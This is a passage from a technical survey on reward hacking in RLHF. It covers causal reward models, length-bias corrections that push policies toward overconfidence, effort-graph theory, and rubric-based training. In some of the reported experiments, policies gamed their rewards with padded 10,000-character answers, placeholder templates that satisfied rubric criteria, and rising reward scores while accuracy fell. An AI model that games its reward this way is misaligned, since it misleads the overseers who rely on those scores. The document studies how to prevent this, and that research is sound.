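CausalRM leaves the preference data alone and changes the reward model's internal structure. As Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, explain, the underlying language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, $h$. CausalRM converts $h$ into two shorter descriptions, $z^c$ for causal factors and $z^{nc}$ for non-causal ones, and computes the reward from $z^c$ alone. Four other parts of the training are meant to keep the two separate:

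- A penalty on $z^c$ removes information that doesn't help to predict preferences.
- A second predictor tries to work out people's preferences from $z^{nc}$, and training adjusts $z^{nc}$ to make it fail.
- A further penalty keeps $z^{nc}$ from growing without limit.
- A decoder tries to reconstruct $h$ from both descriptions, so that neither can simply become empty.

This procedure does not guarantee that the features it treats as "causal" cause quality. Training pushes anything that predicts preferences into $z^c$, the part that determines the reward, and out of $z^{nc}$. If length predicts preferences in the data, training pushes length into $z^c$ whether or not it makes answers better.

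Yang and colleagues found that CausalRM depended less on spurious features than a standard reward model did. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one 94% of the time. On test pairs where the phrase was uninformative, a standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy compared with one trained on clean data, while CausalRM lost 1.7. The training objective alone doesn't explain why CausalRM relied so little on such a useful clue.

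They also trained policies with PPO. The next table covers mathematics problems, where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct. Two of the other methods also try to improve the internal representation. GoalRM trains it to distinguish preferred from rejected responses, and InfoRM uses a single description and penalizes unneeded information.

| Reward model | Correct on familiar preference pairs | Policy's correct answers, familiar problems | Correct on new preference pairs | Policy's correct answers, new problems |
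|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 66.9% | – | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

"Familiar" problems came from the same sources as the training data, and "new" ones came from other collections. CausalRM came first in every column, but much of its advantage over the standard model can be achieved without the causal split. On new problems, CausalRM gained 6.5 points over the standard model, and GoalRM, which has no such split, gained 5.4.

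The most striking case is InfoRM, which scored within half a point of the standard reward model on new preference pairs, yet the policy trained against it answered only half the new problems correctly. During training, the score InfoRM gave the policy kept rising as the policy's accuracy fell. Comparing the two reward models only on preference pairs would not have revealed the 33-point difference between their policies.

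A language model compared the policies' dialogue responses. On familiar prompts, it rated the CausalRM policy's response above the standard policy's in 55% of comparisons and below it in 12%, and the rest were ties. Against the GoalRM policy, the figures were 42% and 16%.

### When removing one bias creates another

Many methods target a single known feature. *ODIN*, by Chen and colleagues, gives a reward model separate outputs for length and quality. Huang and colleagues estimate how scores change with length and subtract that trend after training. Fein and colleagues find a direction in the reward model's internal state that corresponds to an unwanted feature and remove its contribution.

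*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that such corrections can push a policy from one kind of gaming to another, because spurious features correlate with each other. Across 14,375 responses from eight language models to personal disputes, those that sided with a user who was at fault were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A reward that favours short answers could therefore also favour flattering ones.

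The paper's main experiment trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model with a length penalty. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
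| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Neither multiple-choice accuracy nor flattery changed by a statistically significant amount. Without the penalty, training left confidence and factual accuracy about where they had started, so the penalty caused the overconfidence and the drop in factual accuracy. It probably made the model overconfident by discouraging hedges, which take extra words. But the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence lowered factual accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that the model needed, in which case length was partly a cause of quality.

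*Reward Bias Substitution* tested Huang and colleagues' correction for length on five reward models. Across all the answers to a set of general requests, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the correction made the four most recent reward models give lower scores to longer answers. For three of the four, this new bias was stronger than the original one.

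### Why can't a fixed test set tell?

To evaluate a correction, a developer would want to know whether the true reward went up and whether any other spurious feature changed. *Reward Bias Substitution* classifies outcomes by these two answers and proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish the outcomes, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known.

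In the proof, each response has three numbers: $y_1$ for length, $y_2$ for confidence and $y_3$ for quality (the names are only for illustration). The true reward is $y_3$, and the reward model's score is $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$. The correction removes length and leaves $y_2 + y_3$. On the fixed test set, the three numbers are independent.

In the reference policy's responses, each feature has mean zero and variance one, but the features can be correlated. Under the KL penalty, ideal training on a score with weights $c$ moves the average response to $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the correlation matrix. Removing length from the score therefore changes average confidence by $-\rho_{12}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\rho_{13}/\beta$, where $\rho_{12}$ and $\rho_{13}$ are length's correlations with confidence and quality in the reference policy's responses.

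With $\beta = 1$, four reference policies give four different outcomes:

| $\rho_{12}$ | $\rho_{13}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The correction works |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality rises, but so does confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Confidence replaces length |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | The correction removes something useful |

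The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every row, so every score on the test set is the same too. The published proof uses a positive $\rho_{12}$, which makes confidence fall, and counts a change in either direction as a side effect. The argument works equally well with a negative value, which makes confidence rise, as it did in the experiment with the length penalty.

The theorem shows that a fixed test set can mislead, not that it usually does. It also assumes that the test responses don't come from the reference policy. If they do, and $\beta$ is known, a developer can weight each one by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what an ideally trained policy would do. The estimate fails when training favours responses too rare to appear in the sample.

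Many benchmarks also measure only which of two responses scores higher. Halving every score would not change the results on such a benchmark, but under the KL penalty it has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Removing a bias often changes the scale of the scores, so a policy trained on them may change for that reason alone.

### Can preference data identify the causal features?

A developer who knew the causal features could avoid much of this trouble, but *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that preference data can't reveal them. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons, and a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a useful one however many comparisons people make. To find the direct effect of length, the developer would have to change length while holding other features fixed, or make strong assumptions about which features are independent.

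Some features only partly cause quality. A longer answer can be more complete, but length also goes along with hedging and flattery. A correction that removes the whole feature also loses the useful part.

This objection applies fully to CausalRM, which learns its two descriptions from preference pairs alone. It applies less to Crome, whose rewrites approximate interventions and add information that the original comparisons don't contain. But Crome relies on a language model to choose which attributes to change and which version is better, instead of identifying the causes itself.

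### Testing the policy's responses

The proposed remedy is to test reward models on the responses they lead to. A developer would optimise one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, using either best-of-$n$ selection or a short run of reinforcement learning. The developer would then compare the two sets of responses on true reward and on at least length, confidence and flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends repeating the test with at least two unrelated reference policies, since the same correction can help one policy and harm another.

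The paper proves that these measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart, which follows almost directly from defining the outcomes by the same quantities. In practice, the hard parts are measuring the true reward and choosing which features to track. Finding no side effects rules them out only for the measured features.

Hardt and colleagues built the same idea into the original game, where Jury's payoff counts correct decisions after Contestant has responded. In the exam example, waiting for the response reverses which cut-off looks better:

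| Published cut-off | Correct decisions before anyone responds | Correct decisions after coaching |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 81% |
| 79 | 81% | 100% |

A benchmark like RewardBench corresponds to the middle column, and using it to select the cut-off would give the wrong one. For reward models, the right-hand column should instead use the true reward of the new response, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model.

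Under the classical standard, a correction that raises quality is a success even if it also makes the policy more confident. The additional measurements matter because a side effect that is harmless with one reference policy could lower the true reward with another.

### Which reported gains pass?

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published bias corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without side effects. In five cases, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported a higher true reward for optimised policies but didn't track a stated set of other spurious features. The last thirteen didn't measure the change in true reward on a policy's responses.

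The methods described above do better on the first half of the test than on the second:

| Method | Optimisation | Change in true reward | Other spurious features in the resulting responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | Best of up to 32 responses | Up | Not reported |
| CausalRM, mathematics | PPO | Up | Not reported |
| CausalRM, dialogue | PPO | Up, according to a language model | Not reported |
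| Huang and colleagues' length correction | Best-of-$n$ | Up in some cases, down in others | Not reported |
| Length penalty | Reinforcement learning | Down | Confidence rose |

Crome passes only a mild test of resistance to exploitation, in which the reward model picks the best of $n$ responses. This selection moves a policy at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats of KL divergence from the reference policy, or 2.5 nats for 32 responses. In Wang, Du and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning moved policies by more than 100 nats. The figures aren't directly comparable, because reinforcement learning gains less reward per nat. Still, selection can expose only faults that appear among a few ordinary responses.

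CausalRM's mathematics results are the strongest, because a policy trained against the reward model gave more correct answers and no judge could be fooled by its style. But Yang and colleagues checked for length bias and the stock phrase only on fixed test sets, so their trained policies may have picked up other habits. Each task used only one starting model, and developers have the least need for a learned reward in tasks like mathematics.

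## When can a reward make honest effort the best strategy?

A policy may still find another way to game a corrected reward model. A designer can instead leave gaming possible but make honest work score higher. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out exactly when a scoring rule can do this. In their model, the designer decides which kinds of effort to encourage but sees only the features that effort produces.

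### Studying, cheating and copying

Their main example is a student with a test and a homework assignment. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score. An hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test score only, and an hour of looking up answers online adds 3 points to the homework score only. The teacher sees both scores but not how the student earned them.

If the grade depended on the test alone, a student with ten hours would spend them all on cheating and score 30 instead of the 20 they would get by studying. But if both scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 points to the total and an hour of either trick adds only 3, so the student does best by studying for all ten hours. Studying remains the best choice as long as the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade.

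Now suppose that each trick adds 5 points an hour.

| How the student spends ten hours | Test and homework scores if tricks add 3 | Test and homework scores if tricks add 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |
| Five hours on each trick | 15 and 15 | 25 and 25 |
| Cheating on the test only | 30 and 0 | 50 and 0 |

In the last column, splitting the time between the two tricks raises both scores more than studying does, so any rule that gives better grades for better scores will favour gaming.

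### How easily can tricks replace honest work?

Kleinberg and Raghavan represent such problems with an effort graph, which links each action to the features it raises. If the agent puts effort $x_j$ into action $j$, feature $i$ has the value

$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\,x_j\Big),$$

where $\alpha_{ji}$ is the strength of the link and $f_i$ is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The agent has a fixed budget of effort and divides it to get the highest score.

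The theory covers monotone rules, which never lower an agent's score when some of its features rise and none fall. A linear rule is a monotone rule that scores an agent by a weighted sum of its features, with non-negative weights.

The substitutability of an action is the least effort on any mix of actions that matches one unit of it on every feature:

$$\kappa_j = \min_{y \ge 0} \sum_k y_k \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_k \alpha_{ki}\,y_k \ge \alpha_{ji} \text{ for every feature } i.$$

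This number can't exceed 1, because an action can always replace itself. If tricks add 3 points, replacing an hour of studying takes 2/3 of an hour of each trick, or 80 minutes in total, so $\kappa$ is 1. If tricks add 5 points, it takes 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 hours, which leaves the student 12 minutes to raise the scores further.

No monotone rule can get the agent to put any effort into action $j$ when $\kappa_j$ is below 1, but when $\kappa_j$ equals 1, some linear rule makes it optimal to put all the effort there. The proof of the second claim uses linear programming duality, by which $\kappa_j$ is also the highest value a unit of action $j$ can have under weights that make no action worth more than 1. If each trick adds 3 points, weights of 1/4 on each score make studying worth 1 and each trick worth 0.75. If each trick adds 5 points, neither weight can exceed 1/5, so studying is worth at most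 0.8.

The general theorem covers any division of effort among several actions. If some monotone rule can induce that division, a linear rule can too, and an efficient algorithm finds the weights. The agent's budget and how quickly returns diminish may affect which weights are right, but they don't affect whether such weights exist. Finding the best division that a rule could induce is NP-hard in general, but tractable if the designer wants to allow effort on only a few actions.

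### Two checks on one response

The same arithmetic applies to a reward that adds up two checks on a ten-sentence answer to a history question. One check compares each sentence with the sources cited, and the other scores how directly it answers the question. Suppose they give these points per sentence:

| Type of sentence | Source check | Relevance check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant and supported | 2 | 2 | 4 |
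| Copied from a source but beside the point | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Invented to fit the question | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The sentence limit constrains the policy as the ten hours constrain the student. A policy would score highest by gaming if it were rewarded on either check alone, but it scores highest by writing ten honest sentences when the reward is the sum of the two checks.

If each trick earned 5 points, it would earn more than an honest sentence, which earns 4. The designer could then add a third check that gives honest sentences 2 more points and that only a new trick can exploit. An honest sentence would earn 6 points, while each trick would still earn 5.

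Adding a third check won't help if an existing trick also works on it. For example, if each sentence written in a scholarly tone earned 2.5 points on every check, eight of them would score the same as ten honest sentences, however many checks there were. Designers should therefore look for checks that the same honest work satisfies but that each require a different trick to exploit.

The two reward models that Wang, Du and colleagues trained might make a suitable pair, since the same starting policy developed a different fault with each. Some evidence also comes from image generation, where *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reports that when a model exploits one reward, other reward models can detect the problem and give the images lower scores.

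Even when honest work scores higher, the KL penalty can keep a policy gaming, because the penalty depends on how rare a response is under the reference policy and not on the effort behind it. Suppose an honest response scores 4, a gamed one scores 3, and the reference policy produces the gamed one 50 times as often. With $\beta$ at 0.1, ideal training makes the honest response more than 400 times as likely as the gamed one. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained policy still gives the gamed response about 95% of the time. So if the reward favours honest work, a weaker KL penalty makes the policy more honest.

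### Penalties and mixed effort

A reward model can be non-monotone, for example by subtracting points for repetition or excessive length. Suppose that tricks add 5 points an hour but also leave a trace, such as wording that matches answers found online. If the teacher subtracts 2 points for each hour's worth of this trace, tricks are again worth 3 points an hour and studying is the better strategy. The impossibility result covers only monotone rules, so it doesn't exclude this.

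The penalty works only if cheating or copying leaves evidence that honest work doesn't. A student who spends four hours cheating and four copying gets the same scores, 20 and 20, as a student who studies for ten hours. A teacher who sees only those scores can't use any rule to tell the two students apart.

The student in the example also spends all their time on the most valuable activity, because every hour costs the same. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) consider costs that grow faster the more effort a person puts into one activity, which leads people to spread their effort across activities.

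With quadratic costs, the effort spent on each activity is proportional to its value per unit of cost. In the classroom example, if tricks were worth 3 points, effort would be split 4 to 3 to 3 between studying and the two tricks, so studying would get only 40%. An hour of studying would have to be worth 24 points for its share to reach 80%. A KL penalty has a similar effect on a policy.

### Why employers pay fixed wages

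Economists studied the same conflict between measured and unmeasured work much earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure and reward output. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

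Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and divides them as the school asks. The value of the teaching is the hours spent on basic skills times the hours spent on curiosity, so an even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. The school then adds a small bonus for test scores. An hour on basic skills now pays more than an hour on curiosity and is no harder, so the teacher spends all 40 hours on basic skills and the value drops to 40 × 0 = 0.

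This happens because the teacher's burden depends only on the total hours worked. Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly analyse this case too. They show that a fixed wage can then be the best contract, and that incentives for any one task should be weaker when competing tasks are harder to measure. They suggest this may explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a fixed wage.

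A developer can weaken the incentive by using a high $\beta$ or a short training run. This is the opposite of the advice for a reward that already favours honest work, so the developer needs to know which situation applies. Drilling basic skills in the teacher example does not increase curiosity, whereas studying in the classroom example raises both scores.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure and another worker the rest. Developers do something similar when they use a verifier to grade answers to mathematics prompts and a reward model to grade answers to open-ended ones. But the same policy learns from both kinds of prompt, so behavior it learns on one may carry over to the other.

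### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI and conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of optimisation, not a fault that developers can fix. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of a response has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
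- Training makes the policy respond to the evaluation.
- The policy has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
- If the policy can use tools, each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does some fraction of the possible pairs of tools.

The main proposition needs only the first four. The designer gives quality $i$ a weight $w_i$, and the reward gives it a weight $r_i$ if the evaluation covers it. The policy behaves as if its own weights were

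$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i,\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the reward, rather than the designer's actual goals, drives the policy's behaviour. Each quality depends on its own effort, $q_i = g_i(e_i)$, with diminishing returns. Wang and Huang prove that if every quality receives some effort, the policy puts too little effort into each uncovered quality, and total quality is lower than it could be.

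The distortion index for quality $i$ is $D_i = \tilde{w}_i / w_i$, the ratio of the policy's weight on that quality to the designer's. A developer could estimate it before deployment by measuring how strongly the reward model's score responds to each quality. For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, the designer values three qualities equally at 1, and each quality is the square root of the effort put into it.

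| Quality | Weight in the reward | Distortion index | Ideal share of effort | Policy's share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.2 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Pleasantness | 3 | 2 | 33% | 73% |
| Admitting doubt | Not covered | 0.5 | 33% | 5% |

The index ranks the qualities correctly here, and the excess pleasantness resembles the flattery that Wang and Huang want to explain. But they also state that an index above 1 means too much effort, and the accuracy row is a counterexample. Accuracy has an index of 1.1 but gets too little effort because pleasantness attracts so much. The threshold for too much effort depends on the other qualities and is about 1.35 in this example.

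The assumption that each quality has its own effort is a bigger problem, because it rules out the spillovers that made studying worthwhile in the classroom example. Wang and Huang reply that correlation between qualities only weakens the distortion, and that some distortion remains as long as an uncovered quality is imperfectly correlated with the covered ones. They don't prove this claim, and it is false in the classroom example.

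Suppose the teacher wants understanding, which comes only from studying and which neither score measures directly. Test scores correlate imperfectly with understanding because cheating also raises them. But when tricks add 3 points and the scores have equal weight, the student spends all ten hours studying, which produces as much understanding as any rule could. So an incomplete evaluation doesn't make reward hacking inevitable, because hacking also depends on how much effort it takes to raise scores with tricks instead of honest work.

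A reward model with a single output can cover several dimensions of quality, just as a final grade can combine several scores. Wang and Huang also argue that such a model covers only one dimension, but in their own model, a single sum that gave every quality the designer's weight would cause no distortion.

### Do more tools mean more gaming?

Agents are language models that act through tools such as a browser or a code editor. Wang and Huang conclude from the fifth axiom that an agent's reward hacking grows without bound as it gets more tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to evaluate, 10 tools give 10 + 45 = 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who can check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as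 the square of the number of tools.

This last step doesn't follow, because their main proposition shows only that incomplete coverage causes some loss, not that lower coverage causes more. An evaluation that covered nothing would cause no distortion, since the policy's weights would be proportional to the designer's, much as a fixed wage left the teacher free to divide the week sensibly.

The next table shows the share of achievable quality that the policy loses in the same square-root model, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and all qualities equally valuable.

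| Share of qualities covered | Each covered quality has a weight of 1 | Covered qualities share a fixed total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

The prediction holds in the last column but not in the middle one. The last column may be more realistic, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses, so a reward with fewer parts doesn't necessarily push the policy less. But a single check on whether the whole task succeeded can also cover many combinations of tools at once. Wang and Huang propose testing the prediction directly by giving the same base model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. They don't report having run this test.

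### Do extra criteria reduce gaming or move it?

Rewards with several parts are now common, and they can fail just as a single score does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent trained on a weighted sum of five measures: correctness, grounding in evidence, cost, redundancy and valid actions. Around step 1,302, the behavioural measures were still improving while accuracy fell. Each measure added to the reward separately, so the agent could make up for wrong answers by scoring well on the behavioural measures. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a fixed weighted sum can steer training towards the easier parts, even if every part measures something worthwhile.

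The most informative experiments use medical rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on checklists, and a language model judged which criteria each answer met. The score on a benchmark's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on other criteria, which physicians had written and training didn't use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

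Under a weighted sum, a correct decision about urgency may add no more to the reward than a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce. The researchers therefore kept the criteria and changed other parts of the training.

| Change to the reward | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (weighted sum) | 26.0 |
| Different weights | 25.3 |
| Half the response limit | 27.1 |
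| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids its credit | 36.8 |
| No training at all | 54.1 |

Grouping criteria raises the relative value of improving on the hardest one. Suppose a group of three criteria is rewarded only when all three are met, and the policy meets the two easy ones 90% of the time and the hard one 30% of the time, independently. A small improvement on the hard criterion raises the expected reward three times as much as the same improvement on an easy one (0.9 × 0.9 against 0.9 × 0.3). Under an equally weighted sum, the two improvements would count the same.

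Other rules did better than a weighted sum, which is consistent with Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist whenever some monotone rule works, and the weights in a rubric may not be the suitable ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that features rise smoothly with effort, whereas a judge marks each criterion as either met or not met. None of these rewards got the policy back to its untrained score on the physicians' criteria, so perhaps no monotone rule on these criteria would fully work.

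The same method gave different results elsewhere. On similar measures of appropriateness, training on the weighted sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. All the judges were language models, and the tests covered only single responses, although a good doctor would often ask a question first.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes much of the problem to what rubrics leave out. In its sample, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something. A policy can satisfy many of these by writing more. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that asks for advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a stock disclaimer satisfies.

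After a policy was trained on medical prompts with an accurate judge, three frontier models rated it better than the untrained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but rated the untrained policy better on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. So in this case the rubric moved the policy's effort toward completeness and away from correctness and conciseness.

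A weaker judge also gave more mistaken credit. In medicine, the three frontier models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% later on, compared with 15% to 21% throughout for the stronger judge. The most common error was to credit a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one. This error would also weaken a reward that depends on whole groups of criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that a judge may still credit a criterion after someone deletes the text that earned it.

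Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Rubric Dropout* that criteria should require separate tricks to exploit. They trained policies on medical and scientific rubrics and had a stronger judge grade the responses on other benchmarks. For an eight-billion-parameter model in science, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%. Responses late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, a single template that satisfied many criteria at once.

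Removing a random half of the criteria at each training step raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. In medicine the gain was only 2 points. However, a near-duplicate of a removed criterion can still reward the same trick. If three criteria express one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together improved results further in both subjects and at all three model sizes. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most did slightly worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

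In image generation, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) combined a check for the requested objects with a reward based on human preferences. With the object check alone, the model tended to produce simplified pictures with missing backgrounds. Adding the preference reward delayed this problem and made it less severe, but such shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training.

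Before training, a developer can partly estimate how much tricks would raise the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Rewritten groups with voiding conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
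| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Harmless paraphrases changed each reward by about 1 point, so the smallest differences mean little. But under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its most important advice, gain one medical term and score more than 6 points higher. These numbers are rough estimates of the links in an effort graph. They don't measure how easily the policy can produce each edit, which a developer would have to estimate from the reference policy's responses.

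## How should a designer shape a reward when the policy's response can be predicted?

In the exam example, a school that can predict how applicants will respond publishes a cut-off of 79, although the true requirement is 60. A developer can make a similar prediction about a policy, because ideal training under a KL penalty has an exact solution for any reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses that solution to work out which reward the developer should choose, and this reward often differs from the reward model's scores.

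### Exaggerating a preference

Their example is a political question with two possible answers. The reference policy gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user gets a utility of 1 from the left-leaning answer and 2 from the neutral one, and $\beta$ is 1. The developer can use these utilities as rewards or choose other numbers.

| Rewards for the left-leaning and neutral answers | Probability of the neutral answer | User's average utility |
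|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 1.10 |
| 1 and 2 (the true utilities) | 23% | 1.23 |
| 0 and 3 | 69% | 1.69 |

The last column always uses the user's true utilities. With rewards of 1 and 2, training multiplies the odds of the neutral answer by $e$, or about 2.7, which isn't enough to overcome the reference policy's bias against that answer. With rewards of 0 and 3, it multiplies them by $e^3$, or about 20.

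Tripling both utilities or dividing $\beta$ by three would give the same policy, because only the gap between the rewards relative to $\beta$ matters. So with two answers, shaping the reward this way has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. With three or more answers, shaping can change some gaps more than others, while changing $\beta$ scales them all by the same factor.

### Why is the best reward a threshold?

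Wang, Lin and colleagues treat the developer as the leader of a Stackelberg game and the policy as the follower. For each prompt $x$, the leader solves

$$\max_{0 \le r \le B}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}\big[u(x,y)\big].$$

Here $u$ is the user's utility, $r$ is the reward the leader chooses, and $\pi_r$ is the policy that ideal training produces in response. The problem has two levels because the leader's payoff depends on the solution to the policy's optimisation problem.

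Every reward must lie between 0 and $B$. Without the upper bound, the leader could always gain by raising the reward for the best response further, and the policy would end up giving that response almost every time.

Suppose the leader slightly raises the reward for one response $y$. That response becomes more likely and all the others become less likely in proportion. If $U$ is the average utility under the current policy, it changes at the rate

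$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial r(x,y)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi_r(y\mid x)\,\big(u(x,y) - U\big).$$

A higher reward therefore helps if the response is better than the policy's average and hurts if it is worse. The leader should keep raising the rewards of above-average responses until they reach $B$, and lowering those of below-average responses until they reach 0. The optimal reward is a threshold:

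$$r^*(x,y) = \begin{cases} B & \text{if } u(x,y) > m(x),\\ 0 & \text{if } u(x,y) < m(x).\end{cases}$$

A response exactly at the threshold can get any reward in the range. The threshold $m(x)$ must also satisfy a self-consistency condition, which says that it equals the average utility the policy delivers after responding to it:

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{r^*}}\big[u(x,y)\big].$$

The political example satisfies this condition if $B$ is 3. The average utility of 1.69 lies between 1 and 2, so a threshold of 1.69 gives the left-leaning answer a reward of 0 and the neutral answer a reward of 3, the same rewards that produced this average.

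An example with three answers shows how this differs from amplifying the utilities. Suppose the reference policy gives a poor answer 70% of the time, a good one 29% and an excellent one 1%, with utilities of 0, 2 and 3. $B$ is again 3 and $\beta$ is 1.

| Rewards for the poor, good and excellent answers | User's average utility |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 and 3 (only the best answer) | 0.99 |
| 0, 2 and 3 (the true utilities) | 1.61 |
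| 0, 3 and 3 (the threshold reward) | 1.82 |

The true utilities already use the whole permitted range, so rescaling them within the bound would not do better than 1.61. Rewarding only the excellent answer does badly because that answer is too rare for the permitted reward to make it common.

The threshold reward, however, doesn't distinguish good from excellent, so the policy gives the excellent answer only 3% of the time, compared with 7% when the true utilities serve as rewards. A leader with a bound above about 4.9 would set a threshold above 2 and give the full reward only to the excellent answer.

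Hardt and colleagues also found a threshold rule for separable costs, but their threshold applies to the cost of reaching an applicant's features, while the one here applies to a response's utility. They also assumed an all-or-nothing decision, whereas the leader here can choose any reward between 0 and $B$ and still does best using only 0 and $B$.

Both thresholds rise when changes become easier to make. Halving the price of coaching would raise the exam's best cut-off from 79 to 99, and halving $\beta$ would raise the threshold in the political example from 1.69 to 1.98.

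### Finding the threshold from samples

The self-consistency condition looks circular, since the threshold determines the policy and the policy determines the threshold. The exact solution makes it easy to solve anyway. Wang, Lin and colleagues define

$$F(m) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w(y)\,(u(x,y) - m)\big], \qquad w(y) = \begin{cases} \exp(B/\beta) & \text{if } u(x,y)\ge m,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

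and prove that the right threshold is the only value at which $F$ is zero. The function uses only responses from the reference policy, so a developer can estimate it before any training. The method has four steps:

1. Sample $M$ responses to the prompt from the reference policy.
2. Score each one with the reward model, which stands in for the user's utility.
3. Replace the average in $F$ with the average over these samples.
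4. Find the zero by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that must contain it.

Suppose ten samples in the political example contain nine left-leaning answers and one neutral one. At $m = 1.5$, the estimate of $F$ is $(9 \times (-0.5) + 20.1 \times 0.5)/10$, or about 0.55. Since $F$ always falls as $m$ rises, the threshold must be above 1.5. At $m = 1.75$, the estimate is about −0.17, so the threshold must be below 1.75. A few more steps give a threshold of 1.69.

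Sampling can miss rare responses. Ten samples have a 35% chance of containing no neutral answer, in which case the estimated threshold would be 1.

A hard threshold is also fragile, because a small error in a score can move the reward from 0 to $B$. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore use a smooth version in practice:

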